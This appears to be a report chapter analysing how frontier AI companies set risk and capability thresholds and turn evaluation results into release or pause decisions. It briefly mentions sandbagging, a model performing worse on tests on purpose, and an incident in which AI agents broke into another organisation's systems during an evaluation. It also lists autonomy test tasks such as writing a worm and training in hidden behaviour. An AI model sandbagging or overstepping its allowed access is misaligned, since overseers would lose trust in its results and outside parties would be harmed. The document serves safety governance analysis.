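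Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the added risk in absolute terms when AI worsens an existing danger. A 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks. They also point out that the baseline is often unclear. It might be a world without AI, a world with today's AI systems, or a world with only the systems of a company's competitors.

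In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise companies for comparing new models with earlier AI models instead of with people or tools that don't use AI. They worry that this leads companies to gradually accept intolerable risks. For example, a rule might restrict a model only if it raises attackers' success rate by more than 5 percentage points over the models already available. If each of five generations adds 4 points, the rate rises by 20 points and the rule never applies.

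A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's biology threshold, prevents this drift. But if a rival has already released an equally capable model, withholding the second one may prevent very little harm, even though the measured increase since 2021 is large. Koessler and colleagues warn, however, that if every company makes allowance for its rivals' models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several of the twelve companies they studied measure risk relative to competitors. A company could reasonably report risk against two baselines, using the fixed one to decide whether a model is dangerous and one that includes rivals' current models to judge how much harm a restriction would prevent.

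Anthropic's first policy tentatively placed one threshold at the point where AI became the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee et al., 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, objects that a threshold defined as a proportion of existing risk moves when that risk changes. If the risk from biological misuse without AI rose to 10% a year, AI would have to add another 10% before the threshold applied. If better defences reduced the other risks, a model could cross the threshold without having changed. The report adds that published estimates of the baseline differ, so a company can choose whichever one suits it.

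Attackers also differ in what they can already do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that a lone actor may gain information and help with troubleshooting but still lack the skill to do the physical work. A state programme may gain less in relative terms because it is already capable, but a modest improvement could matter more when it also has specialists and laboratories. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each group. A single threshold for all groups would have to be low enough to cover the one that becomes dangerous first.

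### Working back from a risk limit

Showing that a model helps attackers doesn't settle how much added risk is too much. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with that question. A company or regulator sets a risk threshold, builds risk models tracing the paths from a model's capabilities to harm, and then looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the threshold.

This example uses an invented limit, under which AI may not raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by more than 1 in 10,000. The second column of the table shows the assumed increase in each hostile group's yearly chance of success when it has a model at that level. The other columns show this increase multiplied by the number of groups that try, in units of 1 in 10,000, so any figure above 1 breaks the limit.

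| Model's level | Increase per group | 5 groups | 20 groups | 200 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in a million | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 in a million | 0.15 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 7 | 10 in a million | 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 in a million | 2 | 8 | 80 |

With 20 groups, level 7 is the first dangerous level. A threshold needs this kind of justification, which explains why level 6 is acceptable and level 8 would be too late. But the threshold depends on the number of groups, which nobody outside an intelligence service is likely to know. With 5 groups it moves up to level 8, and with 200 it drops to level 5 or lower.

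The choice of limit matters as much. Anderson-Samways and colleagues looked at the risk other industries tolerate of accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. The maximum yearly chance ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion, depending on the country and industry. They tentatively suggested that companies set the threshold for ASL-4, the highest safety level Anthropic had then outlined, somewhere in that range, and the one for ASL-3 a hundred times lower. They also cite an estimate that the yearly chance of a biological attack on that scale, without AI, is above 1%. A threshold set where the risk from AI matched that figure would allow a hundred times more risk than the most lenient industry limit they found.

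Whoever sets a limit also has to state which scenarios and what period it covers. Koessler and colleagues cite American rocket launches, where regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards and later replaced the separate limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A company that set one limit for all misuse of AI would have to divide it between biology, cybersecurity and everything else. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but point out that a biological weapon can take several years to develop and so could fall outside it.

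The strongest argument for risk limits is that test scores don't show how much risk a company accepts. In its model card for Claude 3, Anthropic set a boundary for autonomy at passing at least half of a set of tasks, counting a task as passed if the model succeeded on at least one attempt in ten. Anderson-Samways and colleagues call such a boundary "difficult to quantify in terms of societal risk". A reader can check whether a model passed half of the tasks, but can't tell from this how many deaths the company was prepared to risk, or whether it was stricter about autonomy than about biology. Limits stated in deaths or dollars allow that comparison. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

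They reply that risk estimates are too unreliable to base decisions on. There have been few incidents to learn from, and rare catastrophes are hard to estimate in any field. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. A company that wants to release a model can also exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate. One remedy they mention is to have different assessors estimate separate stages, such as acquiring a weapon and releasing it, so that nobody estimates the total directly.

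Gekker and colleagues also prefer capability thresholds, mainly because experts can agree in advance on what would count as passing. The invented example supports this preference when the decision is made, because it is much easier to agree on whether a model has reached level 7 than on the number of hostile groups. But without some estimate of risk, there would have been no reason to choose level 7, which supports Anderson-Samways and colleagues. A company can use both approaches by publishing the assumptions behind its capability threshold, so that outsiders can see which ones, if changed, would change the threshold.

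By late 2025, AI companies had largely not defined how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against practices from other high-risk industries, and all twelve scored below 25% on this measure. The researchers work at SaferAI, which promotes quantitative risk management, and they drew the criteria from a framework that some of them had helped write. A company that rejects numerical risk limits on principle would score badly on such criteria, but the scoring also accepted measurable conditions that weren't numerical. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in either way.

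### Asking experts what a score means

In most areas, expert judgement is the only available source for the second column of the invented table, the increase in risk at each level. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could supply such figures from results on the Cybench challenges.

The experts considered a scenario in which a cybercrime group had used targeted emails to get into a large American company and now had to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that, without AI, the group had a 25% chance of succeeding at this step. For each of five Cybench tasks, with first solve times from 7 to 330 minutes, the experts estimated the group's chance if it had a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They had 15 minutes per task to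 write down an estimate, discuss it with others and revise it.

The experts estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the models of early 2025, and 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding what was asked. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

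The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed sharply. For a model able to solve a task with a first solve time of 244 minutes, three experts in one group gave final estimates of the criminals' chance of 55%, 60% and 60%. The two experts remaining in the other group both gave 33%. If a company had decided to act when that chance reached 50%, the first group's estimates would have called for action, while the second group's would have been well below the threshold.

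The question fixed the model's abilities, so the two groups disagreed mostly about how much those abilities would help criminals. The first group reasoned that a model that solves hard problems would help a great deal, because many criminals have limited technical skills. The second thought that competition puzzles are too tidy to reveal much about real malware, which involves many connected problems. Testing a model more precisely on Cybench would not resolve this disagreement. Murray and colleagues conclude that the field should build tests closer to real attacks and run uplift studies instead of adding more competition puzzles.

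The mapping also assigns the same 40–65% to every model that has saturated Cybench, however much those models differ.

Some of the same researchers extended the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each they estimated expected yearly damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

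The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and then revise them after a discussion. This took so long that for the other eight scenarios the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different imaginary experts.

On the scenario that both estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The language model sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though its instructions said that this AI could also solve all the easier ones. The experts rarely made that mistake, but their estimates of quantities varied more as the tasks became harder, and the hardest tasks are where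 companies most need help placing thresholds.

In the models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. This count is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, although neither of the two benchmarks behind the estimates tests phishing. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They mainly hope that published figures will let experts find where they disagree.

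Placing a threshold is even harder in biology than in cybersecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of records of flaws and break-ins, whereas biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. It recommends panels that include experts on biological weapons, people who work on defence against them, and specialists who can interpret test scores. Skilled forecasters might be an alternative to such panels, though *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats as an open question whether they can estimate how much a given capability would help with a particular step of a cyberattack.

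### Combining the evidence in a network

Expert estimates go out of date as new evidence arrives, and repeating a long study for every model is impractical. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to keep cyber thresholds current. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence others. Each variable has several possible states, and their probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. When new evidence changes one probability, a program recalculates the others.

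In a small hypothetical network, a phishing campaign succeeds 10% of the time if the AI's messages are of expert quality and 2% of the time if they aren't. Before testing, experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model writes at expert quality, so the campaign's estimated chance of success is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. If the model does well on a test and the 30% rises to 80%, the estimate rises to 8.4%. This would exceed a risk limit of 6%. The company could calculate before testing that the estimate would reach that limit when the chance of expert quality reached 50%.

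This approach replaces the yes-or-no cut-offs that Jackson and colleagues dislike in present policies with a measure of how close a model is to the limit. It can also combine several kinds of evidence. In their phishing case study, they cite an experiment in which an automated tool persuaded 54% of its targets to click on a link, about as many as human experts did, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. That result is fairly direct evidence of message quality. Attack counts are harder to use. The number of phishing attacks recorded in a quarter rose from about 275,000 in 2020 to 1.13 million in 2025, but the period begins more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain all of the increase.

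Jackson and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Security companies, whose reports are a major source of data, have a commercial interest in exaggerating threats. Somebody has to keep revising the network's structure as well as its numbers. There is no set of past AI catastrophes to check the results against. The researchers also accept that statistics can't determine when a risk becomes intolerable. The network can show that the estimate has risen from 4.4% to 8.4%, but society has to choose the 6% threshold.

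### Thresholds stated in hours, costs and scores

A few companies have skipped most of this reasoning and put a number in a policy or model card. The table includes the Claude 3 boundary and three cyber thresholds that Jackson and colleagues describe. Magic is a small company that develops AI for programming.

| Company | Threshold | What testers would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 | Passes at least half of the autonomy tasks, with success on one attempt in ten | Success rates on a fixed set of tasks |
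| Meta | Finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-protected software that would take expert teams a month or more to find, cheaply or quickly | How long expert teams would have needed |
| Magic | Cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure by at least ten times | The cost with and without the model |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Makes people more than twice as productive at key cyber tasks | Working time with and without the model |

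Anthropic's boundary is the easiest to check but has the weakest connection to harm. Meta's describes a real danger but takes a lot of work to verify, because when a model finds an unknown flaw, there is no record of how long people would have taken to find it. Testers could have several expert teams search the same program for a month to see whether any finds the flaw, but this would take many months of skilled work for a single data point.

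Magic's threshold is a ratio, so it has the same weakness as the comparison between heart attacks and shark attacks. A fall in cost from $500,000 to $50,000 might let many more criminals afford an attack. A fall from $500 to $50 would probably change little, because the attack was already affordable. OpenAI dropped its twofold measure when it rewrote its framework, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

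xAI tied its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to benchmark results, though in January 2026 it still had none for cybersecurity. Benchmark scores are convenient for a company with few evaluators, since other people have already written the tasks. Such a threshold inherits any faults in the benchmark, and a score that seemed alarming when a company chose it may reflect only that the questions have leaked into training data.

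A threshold in hours is more meaningful than one in scores, but it also needs a link to the threat. Anthropic's early policy used a range of two to eight hours, which by itself is no reason to think a model becomes dangerous at two hours rather than at one or twenty. By 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon already exceeded eight hours.

A threat model could supply the missing reason for placing a threshold at a particular difficulty. Suppose an attack takes 2,000 hours of expert work, and a criminal group's experts can spend only 1,000 hours on it. Tasks that take an expert up to one hour account for 600 of the 2,000 hours, and tasks that take up to four hours account for 1,200. A model that can do only the tasks of up to one hour leaves 1,400 hours of work, which is too much for the group, while a model that can do all tasks of up to four hours leaves 800, which the group can manage.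 The threshold for this attack therefore lies between one and four hours.

The calculation assumes that the group can trust the model's work. If checking and correcting that work takes a quarter of the time it saves, the four-hour model adds 300 hours of work and brings the total to 1,100, which again puts the attack slightly beyond the group's capacity. An evaluator using this threshold would also need a time horizon measured at a high success rate, because a model that fails on half of its four-hour tasks would leave the experts with much more to do.

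## How policies turn evaluation results into decisions

Suppose evaluators place a capability threshold at level 8 and measure a model at 7.5, with an uncertainty interval that includes 8. The company needs rules that determine whether this result counts as crossing the threshold, who decides, and what must happen next. Some policies fix a cut-off in advance. Others use scores to prompt an expert review, trigger a warning before the model reaches the threshold, or require a written argument that the model is far enough below it.

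### A cut-off fixed in advance

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came closest to an automatic rule. A model met the threshold if it passed at least half of five tasks that tested whether it could act on its own, and it passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. The tasks were to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals access keys, write a worm that spreads to undefended machines, train a hidden behaviour into an open-source language model, break into a web service through a database flaw, and add a feature to a piece of web software. These were placeholders that Anthropic meant to refine. Each attempt had a computing budget of about $1,000, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time.

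Anthropic chose a success rate as low as 10% because it expected that a developer could easily raise a model's rate much higher. In the insider example, a low rate was dangerous because the attacker could keep trying. On Anthropic's reasoning, a 10% rate is a warning even if an attacker has only one chance, because someone may soon improve the model.

The policy set a numerical threshold but worded it ambiguously. The main text defined it as a "50% aggregate success rate on the tasks", which could mean success on half of all attempts. With ten attempts at each of five tasks, that would take 25 successes. Under the rule in the appendix, a model could meet the threshold with only three successes, one on each of three tasks. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 followed the appendix's rule, the more cautious reading.

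One success in ten tries also does not establish a 10% success rate. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. With that rate on all five tasks, it would meet the threshold about 32% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 10% would meet it only about 77% of the time. More tasks or attempts would have reduced the influence of luck.

Anthropic meant these tests to trigger before a model became dangerous. It measured this margin in effective compute, roughly the computing power needed to train an equally good model without better training techniques. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the point where the tests triggered and the point of real concern.

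The buffer had to be larger than the growth in effective compute between tests. Suppose a model triggers the tests at 1 unit of effective compute and becomes dangerous at 6. A model tested just below 1 unit doesn't trigger them. By the next test it has grown to just below 4 units, so it triggers them while the dangerous level is still about 1.5 times higher. If the danger had begun at 3 units, the model would have passed that level between tests. Anthropic also planned to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

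Even this rule left room for judgement. If a model met the cut-off before the next safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it found that the model was not close to the danger level, it could write new tests, update the policy with its board's approval and resume training. A company needs some way to correct a faulty test, but this rule let Anthropic decide whether the test was faulty even though it wanted to continue training.

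After a year, Anthropic reported several departures from the policy. It had completed one round of tests three days late and replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. In the one domain where its evaluations had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, the company had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

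The admission about the buffer matters most, because a sixfold margin is meaningful only if someone can predict how test results will change as effective compute grows. The policy required the margin before anyone knew how to measure it.

### Scores that prompt a review

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI uses test scores to start a discussion. It runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders from different departments.

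The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside evaluators, a laboratory study, or specialists who try to get dangerous help from the model. The group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

The group does not base its decision on any score alone. If every result is below its indicative threshold, the group may, but need not, conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical. It also considers how reliable the tests were. This is an advantage over a fixed cut-off because experts can discount a high score if the answers have leaked into the training data, or distrust a low score if the testers made little effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

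The disadvantage is that outsiders can't tell in advance what result would change OpenAI's decision. The framework doesn't give the indicative thresholds, and even a reader who knew them couldn't predict how the group would weigh the other evidence. Two careful groups could reach different conclusions from the same report, as the two groups of experts did when they estimated what Cybench scores meant for criminals.

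OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI presents this as an example of the safety margins it applies, but doesn't promise to do the same every time.

By November 2026, OpenAI had made the review more demanding. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before external release. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These reviews consider safeguards and access as well as capability, so a model could be safe enough for a sealed research environment but not for employees' computers.

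### Alarms below the threshold

Google DeepMind (2024) built its framework around tests that would alert it when a model was approaching a critical capability level. It planned to run them often enough to be warned before the model reached that level, and described the gap between the warning and the level as a safety buffer that would cover the time between rounds of evaluation. In version 2.0 of the framework, it gave these tests a specific "alert threshold".

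An alert threshold has to allow for progress between assessments and for measurement error. Suppose the critical level is 8, models gain 0.8 between assessments, and a test may score a model 0.5 too low. The alert threshold must be 6.7 or lower. If progress between assessments doubles to 1.6, the threshold has to drop to 5.9. Harmless models would then trigger the alert more often, and people might ignore it. Testing twice as often would avoid this, but would leave less time for each round.

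In October 2024, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six because the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. A company that makes faster progress needs either a wider buffer or quicker tests, and both have drawbacks.

When a model's results on early warning tests reach the alert threshold, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan based on the critical capability level, the test results and how it intends to deploy the model. In 2024 it wrote that these plans should consider the overall balance of benefits and risks. The company must therefore make a plan once the threshold is reached, but it still has to judge what the plan should contain.

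Later versions expanded that judgement. In 2025, Google DeepMind described how it builds on early warnings with a broader assessment, which includes systematically identifying risks, analysing the model's capabilities and explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical commentary by a member of GovAI, welcomes several of the changes but calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

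### A written argument

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its fixed cut-off with a requirement to argue that its existing safeguards were sufficient for each model. It had concluded that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious.

Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met this standard if automated tests showed a fourfold gain in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order it.

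A full assessment had four parts:

- **Threat models.** Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most serious ones, and that it had left out none with substantial risk.
- **Tests.** These had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and staff had to check that a failure was due to the model and not to the test.
- **Elicitation.** Researchers with resources comparable to those of realistic attackers had to be unable to get sufficiently useful results, even from versions of the model without safety training.
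- **Forecasts.** Staff had to estimate informally how much the results might improve before the next full assessment.

Anthropic kept a buffer but no longer gave it a fixed size. Instead, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available ways of improving it after training. This left some margin in case someone stole the model or fine-tuned it.

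The most important change was that Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it couldn't argue that the model hadn't. The model at level 7.5, with an interval that includes 8, would probably have been treated this way. On the same evidence, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could have decided either way, and Google DeepMind, with an alert threshold of 6.7, would have made a response plan.

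The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument was good enough. Before releasing the model, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but they didn't need approval from either. Anthropic also sought comments from internal and external experts, generally to improve its methods later. It expected to ask for comments before a decision only if the issue was high-stakes.

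A written argument can take account of evidence that no fixed test would capture, and readers can challenge its reasoning. But a company with weak evidence can try to make up for it by writing a longer argument, whereas it would have to explain failing a published test. Placing the burden of proof on the company limits this only if the people who judge the argument are willing to reject it.

### Why failures and successes count differently

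When a policy depends on whether a company can rule out a capability, failing an evaluation can be stronger evidence than passing it. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon should also be able to answer questions about common laboratory problems. If it fails those questions despite strong elicitation, it probably can't provide the more difficult help. If it answers them well, it may still lack other skills that the novice would need. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has.

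Failing a test can change the estimated risk much more than passing it, as an invented example shows. Before a test, experts think there is a 10% chance that a model is above a dangerous threshold. A model above the threshold would pass the test 98% of the time, and one below it 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is above the threshold drops from 10% to about 0.6%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 15%.

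When elicitation is poor, a failure is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless. Suppose the testers' prompts are so bad that a dangerous model would pass only 70% of the time and a harmless one 40%. A failure then leaves the chance of danger at about 5%. So a policy that lets a company rule out a capability also needs to specify how hard testers must try to elicit it. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

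As ordinary models improve, passing a test becomes weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. If 95% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability of danger from 10% to just 10.3%. The company can then no longer use the test to show that its model is safe, but the result is almost no evidence of danger either. Anthropic calls this situation in biology a "zone of ambiguity."

Easy tests are useful mainly as a first screen. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed evaluators to start with tests as simple as multiple-choice questions and run harder ones only if the model did well. Its 2024 policy took the same approach to AI research. If a model failed at software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, evaluators could conclude that it had not reached the full threshold.

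Ruling out a dangerous capability because a model fails an easier task assumes that a dangerous model would have the easier skill. The assumption is reasonable if the skill is a necessary step in the attack, such as running basic commands on a computer. It is weaker if the task is merely easier for people, because models can fail tasks that people find simple and succeed at tasks that people find hard. Evaluators should therefore choose screening tasks that are necessary steps in a threat model. Failure is also weaker evidence if a model can recognise a test and perform worse on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging.

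When a model passes every easy test, the company can run slower and more realistic ones or act as though the model has crossed the threshold. The second option is fairly easy if the safeguards already exist, but difficult if the policy calls for a halt in development. A rule that requires companies to assume a crossing when in doubt is therefore hardest to follow at the highest thresholds, where mistakes would also do the most harm.

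### What a company must do after a crossing

The table shows what the policies require once a company has made the relevant finding.

| Policy | Finding | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A model meets the cut-off for ASL-3 | Activate the ASL-3 security measures if they are ready; otherwise pause training and analyse the risk |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A model passes the early warning tests | Draw up a response plan, mainly for security and deployment |
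| Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic can't show that a model is far enough below a threshold | Upgrade to ASL-3 safeguards and check whether the model needs stronger ones |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High | Apply strong security controls and, in biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before external release |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Critical | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
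| Anthropic, 2026 | A model crosses a threshold | Follow the company's own plan for that threshold and report the remaining risk |

Anthropic's earlier policies also covered worse cases. Under the 2023 policy, if a model had passed the danger level during training, the company would lock down access to the model and consider deleting it. Under the 2024 policy, if the full ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures such as blocking certain answers or storing the model on an isolated network. If those weren't enough, it had to withdraw the model from use or, for a security failure, delete it. It also had to stop training any model of equal or greater capability until its security met the ASL-3 standard.

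OpenAI's response to Astra is the clearest test of a rule that calls for a halt. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this incident and the early results on Astra together led the company to slow down. It paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

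OpenAI acted on the 7 August finding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level without waiting for a final classification. It paused work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that such monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, and the largest training run restarted on 28 August.

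On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. The threshold affected OpenAI's decisions, since the company accepted delays and extra costs it could have avoided by waiting for firmer evidence.

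It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but doesn't define that standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it approved Astra's release under the existing one.

OpenAI published some evidence about the safeguards. In tests that tried to get round restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other layers, such as automatic classifiers and limits on access, are meant to catch some of the rest. But the framework gives no figure to compare the 91.5% with. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, had already objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance and so didn't amount to much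 of a commitment.

A precise capability threshold can't make up for vague safeguard requirements. If a policy requires "sufficient" safeguards at level 8 and lets the company decide what is sufficient, the company can agree that a model has reached level 8 and still release it on almost any schedule.

### Anthropic's retreat from a unilateral pause

The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause scaling its models, delay their release, or both, whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for the next level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. For each threshold in the current edition, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals and those it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to take alone.

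Anthropic could carry out its own plan in full and still fall well short of what it believes a capability threshold calls for. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses. But it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which it thinks would probably require security close to SL4, the second-highest level on a scale by the research organisation RAND.

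Anthropic mainly argues that total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also cites ambiguous test results, which weakened the public case for action, and a political climate opposed to regulation. Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

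Earlier policies allowed exceptions for competition, and Anthropic made such an exception the basis of its 2026 policy. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. A footnote in the 2024 policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which applies only if OpenAI confirms the rival's conduct, announces the change, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

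Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their protections before continuing.

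These promises don't cover the case that probably matters most, a close race with a less careful rival. They also apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research, so a model that crossed only the novel-weapons threshold would trigger neither. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so, but neither statement commits it to pausing.

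Every developer can also make the argument from competition, which raises Koessler and colleagues' worry about companies that make allowance for their rivals' models. Anthropic responds by making its reasoning public. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company has also promised to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution to the total is small.

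If a report relies heavily on what rivals are doing to justify a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now both explicitly approve it. The 2024 policy required only that they be told of a decision to release a model. An outside review is required if the public version of a report on a highly capable model omits important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release.

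Whether this is a good exchange depends partly on how much a company would lose by pausing alone. Anthropic fears that if one developer pauses, careless ones will race ahead, but it acknowledges that this has not happened yet. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at a real competitive disadvantage. This shows that a leading company can pause without its rivals' agreement and remain in the market. Anthropic's argument is strongest for a pause of many months, which might be very different.

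OpenAI concluded that companies need shared thresholds, and that there should be proof of adequate safeguards before any company passes the next one. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Perplexity is a simple function of a model's average prediction error, the same kind of measure Anthropic proposed in 2023 for tracking effective compute. Anthropic used the measure to decide when to test for danger, while OpenAI would use it to help define the thresholds themselves.

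Perplexity would give every company a continuous scale that developers already measure, but it has no direct link to a threat model. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do after fine-tuning or with better tools. Companies would also have to use the same text and allow for differences in how their models split it into tokens. OpenAI accepts that other evaluations would have to accompany perplexity, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor a model's reasoning and actions.

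### What the law requires companies to state

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains their thresholds and how they apply safeguards based on their assessments. The law doesn't set a capability threshold or prescribe a success rate, so a company could use any of the four decision rules and still comply. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks.

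The legal duty to follow a published framework makes its promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anyone can check whether a company has broken a rule with a threshold of "at least half of the tasks", but it is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a rule that calls for "a holistic judgement based on all the evidence". Anthropic and OpenAI both address their legal duties in documents separate from their responsible scaling policies, so regulators would not necessarily enforce a stricter voluntary policy.

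The European Union's Code of Practice is more specific. Companies that sign it agree to explain how they use their risk tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to allow a safety margin. For each of the main risks, they must define at least one tier above the one the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the highest tier has to add another.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises safety margins and a written justification for accepting a risk, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. Astra has already reached the framework's highest cyber tier, which matches the Critical threshold. OpenAI would need to define a higher cyber tier to satisfy the Code for Astra and later models.

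## Biological weapons and cyberattack: two thresholds in practice

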